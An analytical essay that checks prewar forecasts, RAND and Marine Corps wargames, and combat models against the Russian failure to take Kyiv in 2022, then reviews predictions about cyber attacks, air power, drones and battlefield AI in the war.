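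This result is worse than the one for local force ratios, which predict battles slightly. The likely reason is that most of a country's people and steel never get near a particular battlefield. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article published by Marine Corps University, similarly argues that theories relying on such indexes may describe competition between great powers well but don't predict particular wars well.

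Material strength still matters. Carroll and Kenkel trained a machine-learning model on the same underlying data, and its predictions improved on guessing by about ten times as much as the capability ratio did, so the data contained useful information that the simple ratio leaves out. But the ratio's improvement was very small, and ten times as much may still be modest. Most disputes between states also never become wars, so a model that predicts disputes well may not predict a battle like the one for Kyiv.

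Michael Beckley, a political scientist, compared possible predictors across 381 battles fought since 1900 and found that income per head predicted the outcome best, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2010). Richer countries may be better at training soldiers and maintaining equipment. But Russia's income per head was more than twice Ukraine's in 2021, so this measure would also have predicted a Russian victory.

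### How often the side that starts a war loses

The base rate for states that start wars was evidence against a Russian victory. Rutland's article in The National Interest cites Lebow's finding that such states have lost 80% of the time since 1945. Lindley and Schildkraut built a database to test whether states start wars rationally, and found that only about a third of the states that started wars have won since 1945, compared with over 70% before 1900.

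The two figures for the period since 1945 cannot both be right if they cover the same wars and use the same criteria, because if 80% of the states that started wars lost, at most 20% won. Only a few dozen wars between states have been fought since 1945, so classifying a handful of them differently would close the gap.

These choices are often difficult. The United States took Kabul within weeks in 2001 and acknowledged defeat twenty years later, so the result depends on when one records it. Russia is ahead in Ukraine if winning means gaining territory, but has so far failed if it means achieving its original aims. How many wars to count is also unclear. Strachan says the war was already in its ninth year in February 2022, and anyone who dates it from 2014 would have to include Russia's easy seizure of Crimea.

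Still, either figure would have been a useful warning to anyone who thought Putin would not start a war he was likely to lose.

### RAND's Baltic wargames

A well-known estimate of how fast the Russian army could take territory came from wargames that RAND ran in 2014 and 2015 about an invasion of Estonia and Latvia. *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank*, by Shlapak and Johnson, reports that in every game Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both within 36 to 60 hours.

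Analysts and military staff played both sides, moving counters for battalions and air squadrons over a map. Experts decided the fights with help from tables based partly on Lanchester's equations. They scored units by their weapons and adjusted the scores for things like training and supply. NATO had about a week of warning, enough to fly in light infantry but not to bring up heavy armour. Russia attacked with about 25 battalions, all equipped with armoured or other vehicles, while NATO had twelve battalions in the area and no main battle tanks.

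The National Interest summarizes the result as a prediction that Russia would "overrun the region" in 36 to 60 hours, but that was the time Russian troops took to reach the capitals. By that measure, Russia was only a little slower in Ukraine, where its troops reached the edge of Kyiv in about three days. The games were a poor guide to what happened next because they did not simulate the fight for a city, and Shlapak and Johnson say that good light infantry can resist stoutly once it has dug in inside one.

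The games' second result should have made people more optimistic about Ukraine. NATO could probably avoid a quick defeat with about seven brigades on the ground, including three heavy armoured ones, supported by aircraft and artillery. Ukraine had 39 brigades and the second-largest artillery force in Europe. It also had far more ground to cover, a much weaker air force than NATO's and a larger Russian army to face, so nobody could simply apply either this result or the 60-hour figure to Ukraine.

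Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) compared the games with the 2022 invasion in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*. They found that the Russian army was worse trained and equipped than they had expected, and could not do on a large scale what it had done on a small one in Syria and the Donbas. Its supply problems made them question whether it could have kept up a fast advance to the Baltic capitals. They also pointed out that Russia expected Ukraine to collapse and did not prepare for serious resistance, whereas the games assumed that it would prepare properly for a war with NATO. If that assumption is right, Russia's failure at Kyiv does not show that the Baltic forecast was wrong.

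The Baltic result also depended on how the defenders used their troops. Wermeling (2018), in *Fighting Russia?*, put similar forces into a model that Biddle had developed and kept troop numbers the same in every run. With defences 10 kilometres deep, Russia always broke through. At 30 kilometres it still broke through unless the defenders were well dispersed and hidden, and even then it came within 3 kilometres of breaking through. At 50 kilometres the defence held, sometimes narrowly. Wermeling adds that only well-trained troops could defend in this way at short notice, so here too the result depends on training, which is hard to measure in peacetime.

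### The Marine Corps game

The Marine Corps University game comes closest to a fair prewar test, because its players did not know what would happen. In the game, as in the war, Russia tried to force a quick surrender, advanced fastest out of Crimea and did not break the defences north of Kyiv. The organizers thought those defences might have held for a long time. The game's hosts call it "remarkably prescient" in *Wargaming a Long War*, an April 2022 article for the Modern War Institute.

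It also got some important things wrong. It had Russia destroying almost the whole Ukrainian air force by the third day and losing 30 to 40 aircraft in the process, but the real Ukrainian air force kept flying. It also had most of the Ukrainian battalions in the Donbas retreating to the Dnipro, but the real army stayed and fought.

The organizers published their account on about the fifth day of the war, when they already knew which similarities to look for. They wrote that Russia could still overwhelm the Ukrainians at any point it chose, and expected its army to learn from its mistakes and resume its advance, so they were not treating the game as a forecast that Kyiv would hold. The game covered only a few days, and its result would have been equally consistent with a Russian victory in the second week. The game is decent evidence against Berger's claim that any model would have had Russia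 winning in 96 hours, but only weak evidence that wargames can predict wars.

### Are models meant to predict?

Defenders of wargames and combat models say these tools should not be judged on how well they predict. *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) answers Michael Kofman's criticism of the Baltic games by explaining that the games were meant to explore and test ideas, including different ways for NATO to position its forces. When the team tested a stronger NATO force, it also made the Russian force 60 to 80% larger, and Russia still could not win quickly and easily.

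A model that overrates the Russian army equally in every run can still show correctly that seven brigades do much better than light infantry alone. The same may be true of wargames about AI. But a shared error doesn't always cancel out. If the Russian army was much weaker than RAND assumed, four brigades might have been enough, and the comparison would have led NATO to spend too much.

RAND's main finding was a conditional forecast as well as a comparison, though, and readers naturally treated it as a forecast. Shlapak and Johnson called the games' findings "unambiguous" and wrote that NATO, as it then stood, could not successfully defend its most exposed members. Regnier, in a critique of how people used the Baltic game, objects to presenting a wargame as if it were as credible as science. Mueller and colleagues reply that experts using open rules can reveal more than a computer model whose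 workings nobody can see. They may be right, but open rules make mistakes easier to find without showing that the answer is correct.

A fair test of a combat model would have to distinguish bad equations from bad inputs. To test the equations, analysts could give the model the actual strengths, positions and supplies of February 2022 and compare its daily advances with the real ones. To test whether it can forecast, they would have to give it only prewar estimates, for many wars, and check whether its Brier score was better than the base rate's.

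To test the claim that models are good at comparing options, analysts could look for places where similar Russian forces attacked Ukrainian defences of different depths, and check whether the deeper defences outperformed the shallower ones by as much as a model like Wermeling's would predict. There should be many such places after more than four years of fighting along such a long front.

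## Reconstructions of the battle for Kyiv

Force counts and combat models can show how many troops Russia had near Kyiv, but we need reconstructions of the battle to learn what their commanders had told them to do. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and two colleagues, RUSI, 2022) gives the fullest account of the Russian side, using captured Russian orders and data from the Ukrainian general staff. Two of the four, including a Ukrainian lieutenant general, took part in decisions they describe, and they call their work testimony, not scholarship.

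### A ten-day plan

Russia planned to overrun Ukraine in ten days and be ready to annex it by August. Missiles and aircraft would first hit air defences, airfields, headquarters and ammunition depots, but spare the power stations and railways that the occupiers would need. Russian agents would kill or capture the country's leaders. Airborne troops would seize Hostomel airport, whose runway can take the largest transport planes, so that reinforcements could land there. Meanwhile, one ground force would advance on Kyiv from the Gomel region of Belarus, down the west bank of the Dnipro, and another would surround the city from the east. A separate attack would trap about half of Ukraine's army in the Donbas.

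Russia's security service, the FSB, expected little resistance after that. Its surveys had described Ukrainians as mostly apathetic and distrustful of their leaders. Pro-Russian members of the captured parliament would form a "Movement for Peace" and ban resistance, and any region that kept fighting would lose its electricity, water and money from the central bank. The army's main task was to arrive quickly. Its units had orders to drive along the roads in column and bypass anyone who fought back. According to a timetable that Ukrainians captured near Kyiv, one Russian tank army expected to be mopping up "individual scattered units" by the tenth day.

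Russia's plan was less reckless than it now looks. Collins, Kofman and Spencer (2023) point out in *The Battle of Hostomel Airport* that Moscow had run similar operations in Czechoslovakia in 1968, Afghanistan in 1979 and Crimea in 2014. Speed worked again in southern Ukraine in 2022, where Melitopol and Kherson fell with very little fighting.

Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that the Russian plans had no fallback if speed failed and no point at which commanders were supposed to check whether things were going well. Re:Russia, a website that analyses Russian politics, argues that the plans left these out because the promise of an easy victory was an argument for starting the war, and planning for failure would have undercut it.

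### Where it broke down

About 200 Ukrainian national guardsmen, mostly new conscripts and support staff, were left to defend Hostomel after the rest of their brigade had gone east. They shot down several helicopters and held out for about two hours before their ammunition ran low. The Russians who landed had no tanks or artillery and could not stop Ukrainian guns from shelling the airfield. That evening the Ukrainians briefly retook it in a counterattack and cratered the runway before they left. The column from Belarus arrived the next morning and took over the airport, but transport planes could not land there.

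That column had met few Ukrainian troops. Ukraine's general staff had expected the main attack in the Donbas and began moving forces north only about seven hours before the invasion. The battalion responsible for Kyiv's western side was still at its base south of the city, according to the Modern War Institute. It had to travel a hundred kilometres or more through streets full of fleeing civilians, while the Russians had to cover 150 kilometres of open road. One company reached the Irpin without its rifles because the truck carrying them had broken down. The Ukrainians had blown up few bridges, if any, on the first day.

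Zabrodskyi and colleagues attribute the Russians' failure to push through mainly to the state of their troops. Most units got their orders no more than a day before crossing the border. They lacked ammunition, fuel, food and working communications, and some had maps so old that whole towns were missing. Many soldiers drove into towns with their weapons unloaded. Units crowded onto the same roads and blocked them. When soldiers stopped to ask residents where they were, someone would report their position and Ukrainian artillery would open fire.

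The government did not collapse either, and Zelensky stayed in Kyiv. In the week before the invasion, police had arrested dozens of suspected saboteurs in the city, and the Ukrainian security service broke up most of the rest of the Russian network. The army and police handed out a reported 25,000 rifles in Kyiv, and the delay at Hostomel gave volunteers time to collect them.

Terrain then became a serious problem for the Russians. The Irpin river is only ten to twenty metres wide in many places, so an army can cross it on pontoons. A Kyiv businessman who ran off-road races there realised that blowing up a dam would flood the area. He got a meeting with the commander of Kyiv's defence through an official he knew, and his team helped an army engineer blow up the dam. The river widened to more than four hundred metres in some places. But a closed sluice gate held the water back from Moshchun,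 so the Russians kept building pontoon bridges there, and Ukrainian artillery kept destroying them. Engineers widened the hole in the dam on 7 or 8 March, and the rising water eventually made bridging hopeless there too.

Zabrodskyi and colleagues credit the massed fire of two artillery brigades with stopping the attack. There were too few Western anti-tank missiles to do most of the damage, though they got more attention. Russia had about twice as many guns in the war as a whole (2,433 to 1,176) but couldn't bring enough of them, or enough shells, up to Kyiv.

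Ukraine's air defences survived because many of them had moved. In the first 48 hours Russia attacked about 75% of the stationary sites but only about 10% of the mobile ones. Once scattered, however, the batteries struggled to work together and at first shot down only 12–18% of Russian cruise missiles. Russian commanders also tended to assume that a strike had succeeded unless told otherwise, so their aircraft flew into danger without jamming equipment.

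### Did Russia outnumber the defenders by 12:1?

Zabrodskyi and colleagues give the 12:1 ratio of Russian to Ukrainian forces for the route from Gomel, even after Ukraine had rushed special forces and new battalions there. In Cohen and O'Brien's study, Strachan denies that Russia had even a 3:1 local advantage and adds that it had not tried to achieve one.

The RUSI figure is better supported. Strachan relies on the total number of Russian troops around Ukraine, which doesn't measure the balance north of Kyiv. Russia also designed its plan to create a local advantage by hiding the main attack and tying down Ukrainian brigades elsewhere.

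Zabrodskyi and colleagues don't give the troop numbers behind their 12:1 ratio in Russia's favor. The Modern War Institute estimates that about 30,000 Russians came down the west bank, which would imply about 2,500 defenders. That is plausible if you count only regular soldiers. If 10,000 armed volunteers had joined them, the ratio would have been 2.4:1.

Most of the Russians in this count were also unable to fight. On 6 March a Ukrainian drone spotted 200 to 300 vehicles waiting to cross the Irpin by a single pontoon bridge. Russia probably had far more than a 3:1 advantage in the area as a whole, but much less on the Kyiv side of the river, where it needed one. An analyst who had known the 12:1 figure in advance would probably have been even more confident that Kyiv would fall.

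### Which causes could anyone have foreseen?

The failure had three kinds of causes: flaws in this plan, lasting weaknesses of the Russian military, and Ukrainian strengths. Outsiders could have known about some causes of each kind.

| Group | Cause | Could outsiders have known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| This plan | Secrecy left troops unprepared | Partly; Ukraine saw signs of it but misread them |
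| This plan | Too many lines of attack | Yes; many analysts thought it an advantage |
| This plan | No single commander and no fallback | Probably not |
| Russian military | Improvised units and weak junior leaders | Yes, but not how much they would matter |
| Russian military | False reports and poor checks on strikes | Partly |
| Ukraine | Strong artillery and air defences | Yes |
| Ukraine | Many experienced reservists | Yes |
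| Ukraine | Dispersal just before the attack | The training for it, but not the timing |
| Ukraine | Flooding of the Irpin | Hardly |

Russia's secrecy about the invasion hurt its own forces most around Kyiv and did little to hide the plans from Washington. According to *What Russia Got Wrong* (Massicot, 2023), American officials told the Kremlin three months before the invasion that they knew its plans, but Putin still kept the plans from his troops and most of his senior leaders. Ukrainian intelligence intercepted messages showing that the soldiers near Gomel did not believe they were going to war and had not prepared for one, and took this as evidence that the threat to Kyiv was a bluff. Anyone who believed both the American warnings and the Ukrainian intercepts could have concluded that an unprepared army was about to attack, but there is no sign that anyone did.

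Massicot's *Russia's Repeat Failures*, written six months into the war, argues that Russia took on more operations than its forces could handle. Russia sent in nearly all its soldiers at once, on several fronts, without the protection they needed against ambushes.

In *Fractured Strategy*, a 2025 report for the Saratoga Foundation, an American think tank, Roger McDermott puts more weight on lasting weaknesses. He blames systemic failures in how Russia's political and military leaders run a war, according to the National Security Journal. One example is the official label "special military operation", which left the army without a legal basis for mobilisation. Low (2025), in *Anatomy Of A Failed War*, summarises the argument as a chain of failures that began with a "political fiction", the belief that Russia could subdue Ukraine quickly. Rigid central control, poor logistics and inadequate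 training then compounded the failures.

But if one false belief caused the other failures, the same army might have done much better with a better plan. Some evidence supports this. At Mariupol, Russian troops expected a hard fight and knew their job was to take the city. They suffered heavy losses at first, then reorganised and took it. Russian pilots, flying from bases away from the confusion on the ground, began to change their tactics on about the third day. Even the retreat from Kyiv went well, with so much covering fire that the Ukrainians thought another offensive was starting.

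A better army might also have made a bad plan work. Russian commanders had assembled their battalion tactical groups from parts of larger units, and about half the soldiers in a group were largely strangers to each other. Few junior leaders could improvise once their orders stopped making sense. Senior officers did not move forward and restore some order until late March.

The false belief may also have been a lasting weakness. Kofman observes in *The Russia-Ukraine War Military Operations and Battlefield Dynamics* that political assumptions often override military logic. *Brass tacks*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, compares the invasion to the start of the first Chechen war in 1994, when Russia made many of the same mistakes. Every forecaster could have drawn on that precedent, but also on Russia's easy seizure of Crimea. Observers can also overstate the army's faults.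 Massicot recalls in *How Russia Recovered* that after Kyiv many observers wrongly decided the Russian military was rotten and close to collapse.

Supply is hard to place in any one group. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* lists logistics among the Russian military's main deficiencies. Collins and colleagues deny that there was a general logistical failure, and credit the Ukrainians who blew up bridges, flooded rivers and ambushed convoys. Foreign Affairs' *How Not to Invade a Nation* (2022) blames planners for not preparing to supply an army that met resistance. Most units near Kyiv carried supplies for only three or four days because they expected to have won by then. That plan left them short in the first week, and Ukrainian attacks on their supply lines helped prolong the shortage.

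Some of Ukraine's strengths looked like weaknesses before the war. Low pay had driven many soldiers out of the army since 2014, which left it short of specialists but also meant that many civilians had military training. Russian planners assumed Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops. Ukraine's limited supply of artillery ammunition was a real weakness. It had enough for just over six weeks of heavy fighting, and the battle for Kyiv lasted a little over five. If Russia had prepared for a longer battle from the start, Ukraine might have begun to run out of shells before it ended.

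### Did Kyiv nearly fall?

Collins and colleagues write that the initial assault was "not doomed to failure". Zabrodskyi and colleagues say the plan could have succeeded if Russia had carried it out competently, and that it came much closer to succeeding than most people realise. The best evidence is from the first afternoon. If the transport planes had landed, a thousand or more Russian soldiers would have been about twelve miles from the centre of Kyiv, with only one understrength battalion, still arriving, in their way. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia’s failure to take Kyiv was pure luck* (2024), an opinion piece, calls this the moment of greatest danger for the modern Ukrainian state.

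Luck helped both sides, though. According to the Modern War Institute, two of the four cruise missiles Russia fired at the Hostomel base failed to explode. But the Ukrainians also had bad luck with the truck full of rifles, and they left a bridge at Moshchun unguarded until a Russian company drove across it on 27 February. Some apparent luck was the result of preparation. Police had blocked Kyiv's runways with vehicles and mines the day before the invasion, after a warning reportedly from the CIA.

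Cohen and O'Brien reply that a column entering Kyiv might have fared badly anyway. Fighting in Kharkiv and Bucha is better evidence for this than their comparison with Mariupol. In Kharkiv, Russian special forces drove into the city in light vehicles and were cut off. They refused to surrender, telling the Ukrainians that larger units were coming, and the Ukrainians destroyed them. On 27 February a Russian column entered a narrow street in Bucha, just outside Kyiv. Ukrainians hit the first and last vehicles, trapping the rest, and destroyed about fifty vehicles in all, mostly with artillery.

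The reply is weaker for the afternoon of 24 February, because most of Kyiv's volunteers did not have rifles yet. Russia also didn't need to control the whole city that day if it could capture or kill the government. In the Los Angeles Times' *Battered Ukraine air field was key to Russian plan* (2022), John Spencer, a co-author of the Hostomel article, argued that an invader who gets that far has "won the war", even if a large insurgency follows. That may be too strong, because many Ukrainian units were already fighting without instructions from above and might have carried on without Zelensky.

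An example with invented numbers shows how much this dispute matters for the forecasts. Suppose Russia had to take a usable airfield, land reinforcements, reach the government's buildings and bring down the government. If each step had an 80% chance once the previous one had succeeded, the whole operation would work $0.8^4$, or 41%, of the time. Suppose also that if it failed, the ground columns still had a 30% chance of taking Kyiv. The total chance is then

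$$0.41 + 0.59 \times 0.30 = 0.59$$

If Kyiv was about this close to falling, a 60% forecast of its fall was fair. A 90% forecast would have been justified only if the Russian columns had an 83% chance of taking the city after the airport plan failed, and none of the reconstructions supports that figure.

If Cohen and O'Brien are right, getting through the city was much harder. If we give that step a 30% chance of success and the ground columns a 15% chance, the total falls to 28%. A forecast of 60% would then have been about double what it should have been, and a forecast of 90% was too high on either view.

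We should also judge a forecast by what the forecaster could have known at the time. Few outsiders knew that Kyiv's western side was almost undefended or how badly prepared the Russian soldiers were. Knowing the first would have raised their estimates of the chance that Kyiv would fall, and knowing the second would have lowered them.

### How far to trust the reconstructions

The main accounts are not fully independent. Liam Collins and John Spencer wrote the Modern War Institute study and, with a third author, the Hostomel article. The study's list of Russian assumptions closely follows the one in the RUSI report, partly word for word. Kofman, Cohen and O'Brien had earlier judgements to defend. The RUSI verdict is harder to attribute to such a motive, since it reflects badly on where Ukraine had placed its troops.

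Even closely related accounts disagree about basic facts. The Modern War Institute study reports that up to 4,000 Russian soldiers were waiting on 41 transport planes, while the article by Collins and colleagues reports about 1,000 on 18. The Washington Examiner's *How Ukraine won the battle for Kyiv* puts the number of defenders at Hostomel at roughly 400, twice the usual estimate. Ryan noted in *The Battle for Hostomel* in 2023 that few accounts of the battle by military experts were available in English.

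Most of the detailed testimony is Ukrainian. Researchers have access to captured Russian orders but not to the Russian command's records, so they can only guess why the transport planes turned back. The reason might have been the damaged runway, the loss of six or seven helicopters or the delay in securing the airfield. Ukraine's casualty figures were also secret when the RUSI report appeared, which makes it hard to judge how much longer the defenders could have held out.

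Nobody can test how the battle would have gone with an intact runway. The nearest substitute is to compare Kyiv with other cities that Russia attacked in the same week, such as Kherson, which fell with little fighting, and Kharkiv, which held. But Kherson is hard to compare with Kyiv because Ukraine had no major units defending the approach from Crimea, although its national defence plan called for them. In November 2022 Ukraine was still investigating why those units were absent.

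## Predictions about cyber attack, air power, drones and military AI, checked against the war

The Ukrainians stopped the attack on Kyiv mainly with artillery, but some of the boldest predictions before the invasion were about newer technology. Forecasters expected hackers to paralyse Ukraine and aircraft to destroy its air defences within days, but neither happened. Drones did not look like the leading technology in February 2022, yet they became one of the main causes of casualties. The forecasts about technology resemble claims about AI more closely than the other 2022 forecasts do, because forecasters inferred how a technology would change the war from what it could do.

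### Cyber attack

Before the invasion, William Courtney and Peter Wilson of RAND warned that Russia might use cyber weapons on a massive scale to create "shock and awe causing Ukraine's defenses or will to fight to collapse". Some people thought hackers could do so much damage that Russia would not need to invade. Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict, predicted only that an invasion would probably open with cyber attacks.

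Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk quoted these predictions in *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'*, published in War on the Rocks in February 2022, and argued that cyber operations would give Russia marginal gains at best. Their main evidence was Russia's record in Ukraine. Russian hackers had cut off electricity in parts of the country for six hours in 2015 and 75 minutes in 2016. NotPetya, destructive software that they released in 2017, cost Ukraine about half a percent of its GDP but also spread to Russia and hit the state oil company Rosneft. Maschmeyer and Kostyuk also reported that statistical tests on thousands of cyber and military operations from 2014 to 2016 showed no significant correlation between the two.

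Their explanation was that a hacker has to find a flaw in a system that someone else designed and runs, and then exploit it without alerting the owner. That forces a trade-off between speed, the strength of the effect and control over it, but an army on the move needs all three at once. NotPetya, for example, had a strong effect, but its makers lost control of it.

Russia opened the war with cyber attacks, as Healey had predicted. An hour before its troops crossed the border on 24 February, hackers from Russian military intelligence attacked the satellite internet service of Viasat, an American company whose customers included Ukraine's army and police. They broke into the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. This cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, according to the Carnegie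 Endowment study *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022). Microsoft counted 22 Ukrainian organisations that Russian hackers attacked with data-destroying software in the first week. Bateman thinks Russia's wartime attacks may be the largest series of destructive cyber attacks ever.

Ukraine kept functioning, and it is hard to tell how much the Viasat hack hurt its army. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first called it "a really huge loss in communications". He later said that the army had used Viasat only as a backup and that its landlines had kept working. Ukrainian commanders near Kyiv lost contact with front-line soldiers, but they blamed jamming, which drowns out radio signals. Bateman finds it plausible that the hack made these communication problems worse. Dmitri Alperovitch, the forecaster with the best grade on Scott Alexander's list, called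 the hack perhaps the most strategically important cyber operation ever conducted in wartime. Another analyst, James Lewis, thought it gave Russia no military advantage.

The attacks soon became less frequent. Microsoft counted about three a week over the next five weeks, and about one a week from mid-April to late June. In April, hackers tried to cut power to between 1.5 and 2 million people, but Ukrainian defenders and the security company ESET stopped them. Bombs and missiles were much more effective at cutting power. In early November, Zelensky said that physical attacks on the power system had left 4.5 million people without electricity.

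Bateman gives three main reasons why Russia's cyber attacks had limited effect. Russia lacked the capacity to keep up the pace for more than a few weeks, its army was bad at using precise intelligence, and Ukraine defended itself well with a lot of foreign help. The shortage of capacity explains the decline best, since new kinds of destructive software became rare at about the same time as the attacks did. But it can't explain why the attacks did so little in the first week, when Russia was using what it had saved up. Ukraine's preparations explain that better. Ukraine had invested in cybersecurity for years, and many companies owned its internet networks, so no single attack could take them all down. When hackers attacked Ukrtelecom, the largest landline provider, in March, the attack and the company's response cut connectivity by 85%, but most of the service was back the next day.

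Two NATO intelligence officials, David Cattler and Daniel Black, deny that the cyber attacks failed. They wrote in April 2022 that cyber operations had been Russia's "biggest military success to date" in the war. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success, and clear resolution criteria would have prevented that part of it. Hackers probably can help an invading army on its first day. But Russia's hackers did not make Ukraine's defences collapse, and Cattler and Black agree that no single kind of operation decides a war.

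The evidence comes from Kyiv, which had reasons to hide damage, and from software companies, which had reasons to advertise how well they had defended their customers. But the paralysis that Courtney and Wilson warned about would have been hard to hide. Russia Matters' *Why Hasn't Russia Unleashed 'Cybergeddon' in Its War on Ukraine?* (2022), a round-up of expert opinion from the war's tenth week, cites reports that the power grid and communications were still largely working.

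Maschmeyer and Kostyuk deserve credit for publishing their forecast before the outcome was known. They were less accurate about how hard Russia would try. They took the intrusions discovered in January as signs of short-term, opportunistic planning, but the attacks around 24 February must have taken a lot of preparation. AI that could do a skilled hacker's work would ease the shortage of capacity that Russia faced, though it would also help defenders.

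### Air power and electronic warfare

On 14 February 2022, The Daily Telegraph's *How a Russian invasion of Ukraine could play out* (2022) predicted that Russian missiles and aircraft would "easily" overwhelm Ukraine's ageing air defences. Reuters' *What happened to Russia's Air Force?* (2022) reported that analysts had expected Russia to try to destroy those defences and the Ukrainian air force immediately.

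Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, made a more careful forecast that month in *Ukrainian Air Defence Options in the Event of a Russian Attack*. He expected Russia to quickly destroy the Ukrainian long-range missile batteries that could hardly move because they lacked spare parts, as well as Ukraine's fighters if they challenged Russian aircraft near the front. But he thought mobile batteries kept back from the front could still threaten any aircraft that flew deep into the country. He expected the resulting losses to be painful for Russia but "not prohibitive".

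This was close to what happened, since Russia hit most of the stationary sites but few of the mobile ones. From early March, its aircraft could fly over Ukrainian-held territory only at very low altitude, where soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles could reach them. Losses on those flights became too heavy to sustain, and the flights stopped by April, according to *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence*, a November 2022 RUSI report by Bronk, Nick Reynolds and Jack Watling. Bronk identified the right mechanism but underestimated its effect. He did better than the newspaper largely because he asked which air defences could move.

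Bronk did worse at explaining the failure while it was happening. On the fifth day of the war, in RUSI's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing Russian Air Force*, he tried to explain why about 300 modern Russian aircraft seemed to have largely stayed on the ground. He suggested that Russia might be short of guided bombs, afraid of shooting down its own planes, or aware that its pilots had too little practice. In November he corrected himself on Kofman's podcast *The Russia Contingency* (2022). The aircraft had in fact flown several hundred sorties a day in the first three days, up to 300 kilometres behind the lines, mostly against air defences. Bronk was right that Russia had failed to win control of the air, but he had tried to explain something that had not happened. Other early diagnoses of what went wrong in 2022 may have the same problem.

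The explanation he and Watling gave on the podcast is more convincing. Russian agents often knew where the Ukrainian batteries were, but the information reached the air force too late for it to hit batteries that had moved. Russian commanders judged whether a strike had worked by asking the pilot, looking at poor satellite images the next day, and listening to Ukrainian radio. Ukrainian crews knew this and announced on the radio that their equipment was broken. Kofman had the impression that planners would assign one to three cruise missiles to an airbase and discover weeks later that it was still working. He also pointed out that winning control of the air over Ukraine would have taken months, which did not fit Russia's plan for a quick victory.

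*The failures of Russian Aerospace Forces in the Russia–Ukraine war*, a 2024 journal article, similarly attributes the failures to Russian doctrine and poor intelligence, along with Ukrainian resolve and inventiveness. Comparing aircraft could not have revealed these factors. The Russian fighters were indeed much better than the Ukrainian ones, and after three days of air combat the Ukrainians concluded that they could not fight that way again.

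Jamming helped Russia more than hacking did. In the first days, Russian forces jammed Ukrainian radars and sent up target drones that filled the radar screens with hundreds of false contacts. Ukraine's air defences did not begin to recover until the third day. They recovered partly because Ukrainian engineers had modified their Soviet-built radars, so the radars did not always react as the Russians expected. Near Kyiv, jamming grounded Ukrainian drones during the opening days and weeks. But Bateman notes that jamming also disrupted Russia's own communications.

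In autumn 2023 Russia began using large numbers of glide bombs, whose wings and guidance kits let a plane release them from far away. An analyst who had concluded in April 2022 that Russian air power hardly mattered would therefore have been wrong within two years. By summer 2026 Russia was dropping hundreds of heavy glide bombs a week on Ukrainian positions and nearby cities, as Bronk reports in RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026).

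### Drones

According to Oxford's Changing Character of War Centre, the leading technologies in February 2022 seemed to be armour, anti-tank missiles, artillery and air power. Azerbaijan had used the Turkish TB2, a large armed drone, very successfully against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, but in the first months of the Russian invasion observers saw the drone as slow and ineffective. Bronk was more positive on the fifth day, writing that TB2s had inflicted significant losses on Russian columns in some areas. But those columns had driven beyond the cover of their own air defences, which gave little reason to expect the TB2's success to last.

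Most of the drones that later did so much damage at the front were types other than the TB2. Many were FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using an onboard camera and typically crashes into the target to set off an explosive charge.

The most recent figures come from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, its military's drone branch. The branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, reported that it hit 13,468 Russian soldiers in September 2026, 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in November, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026). If both November figures are right, the branch caused about 29% of Russian casualties that month.

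The share for all drones is probably higher, because Brovdi's count leaves out drones that other Ukrainian units fly. However, both figures come from one side in the war. The drone forces check their strikes in DELTA, a Ukrainian system for sharing battlefield information, but outsiders can't repeat the check. The 49% rise from September to November may reflect Russia sending more soldiers forward rather than better drones, since total Russian casualties set records in both October and November.

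Drones still have obvious weaknesses, and fog appears to be one. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the daily count of Russian troops hit fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November, when Russia attacked in fog toward Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. An attack normally exposes more soldiers, so the fog may have mattered more than this 36% drop suggests, though one day is not much evidence.

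Long-range drones have grown in number as well. Bronk writes that Russia launched several waves of strikes a week through most of 2025 and 2026, generally beginning each with many hundreds of drones. In summer 2026, Russian factories were making more than 6,000 a month. Ukraine also sends hundreds at a time, mainly against Russian oil and gas facilities. Russia stops most of them, but a handful can do major damage because these facilities burn easily and are hard to protect.

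The forecasters who got cyber attack and air power wrong assumed that Russia would use the technology about as well as anyone could. Those who doubted drones made the opposite mistake of judging the technology by the drones already in use. A single drone is slow, fragile and easy to jam. Forecasters could not easily have foreseen from the TB2's performance what would happen once both armies had enough drones to accept losing most of those they launched.

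### What AI adds

AI has four main uses in the war in 2026. Target recognition software picks out vehicles or soldiers in drone video, so one person can search more footage. In terminal guidance, a pilot selects a target and the drone's computer steers it over the last stretch, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Data fusion combines reports from drones, satellites and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. AI also helps planners of long-range strikes choose routes and timing that avoid air defences.

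CSIS's *Lessons from the Ukraine Conflict*, published in May 2025, puts autonomous systems first in a list of five developments that have defined the war. That may be right, but the effect of autonomy is hard to separate from the effect of the number of drones. Brovdi's monthly totals, for example, don't distinguish between soldiers hit with the help of AI and soldiers hit by drones that a pilot steered all the way.

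The number of hits depends on how many drones an army launches, *N*, and the chance *p* that each one hits:

$$\text{Hits} = N \times p$$

Mass production raises the number of drones launched, *N*, while AI guidance should mainly raise the hit rate, *p*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army goes from launching 10,000 drones a month with a 20% hit rate to launching 30,000 with a 40% hit rate. Its monthly hits rise from 2,000 to 12,000. More drones alone would have raised them to 6,000, and better accuracy alone to 4,000. Because the two effects multiply, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. On a logarithmic scale, production accounts for 61% of the growth and accuracy for 39%. AI's share would be less than 39% if some of the accuracy came from better pilots or cameras.

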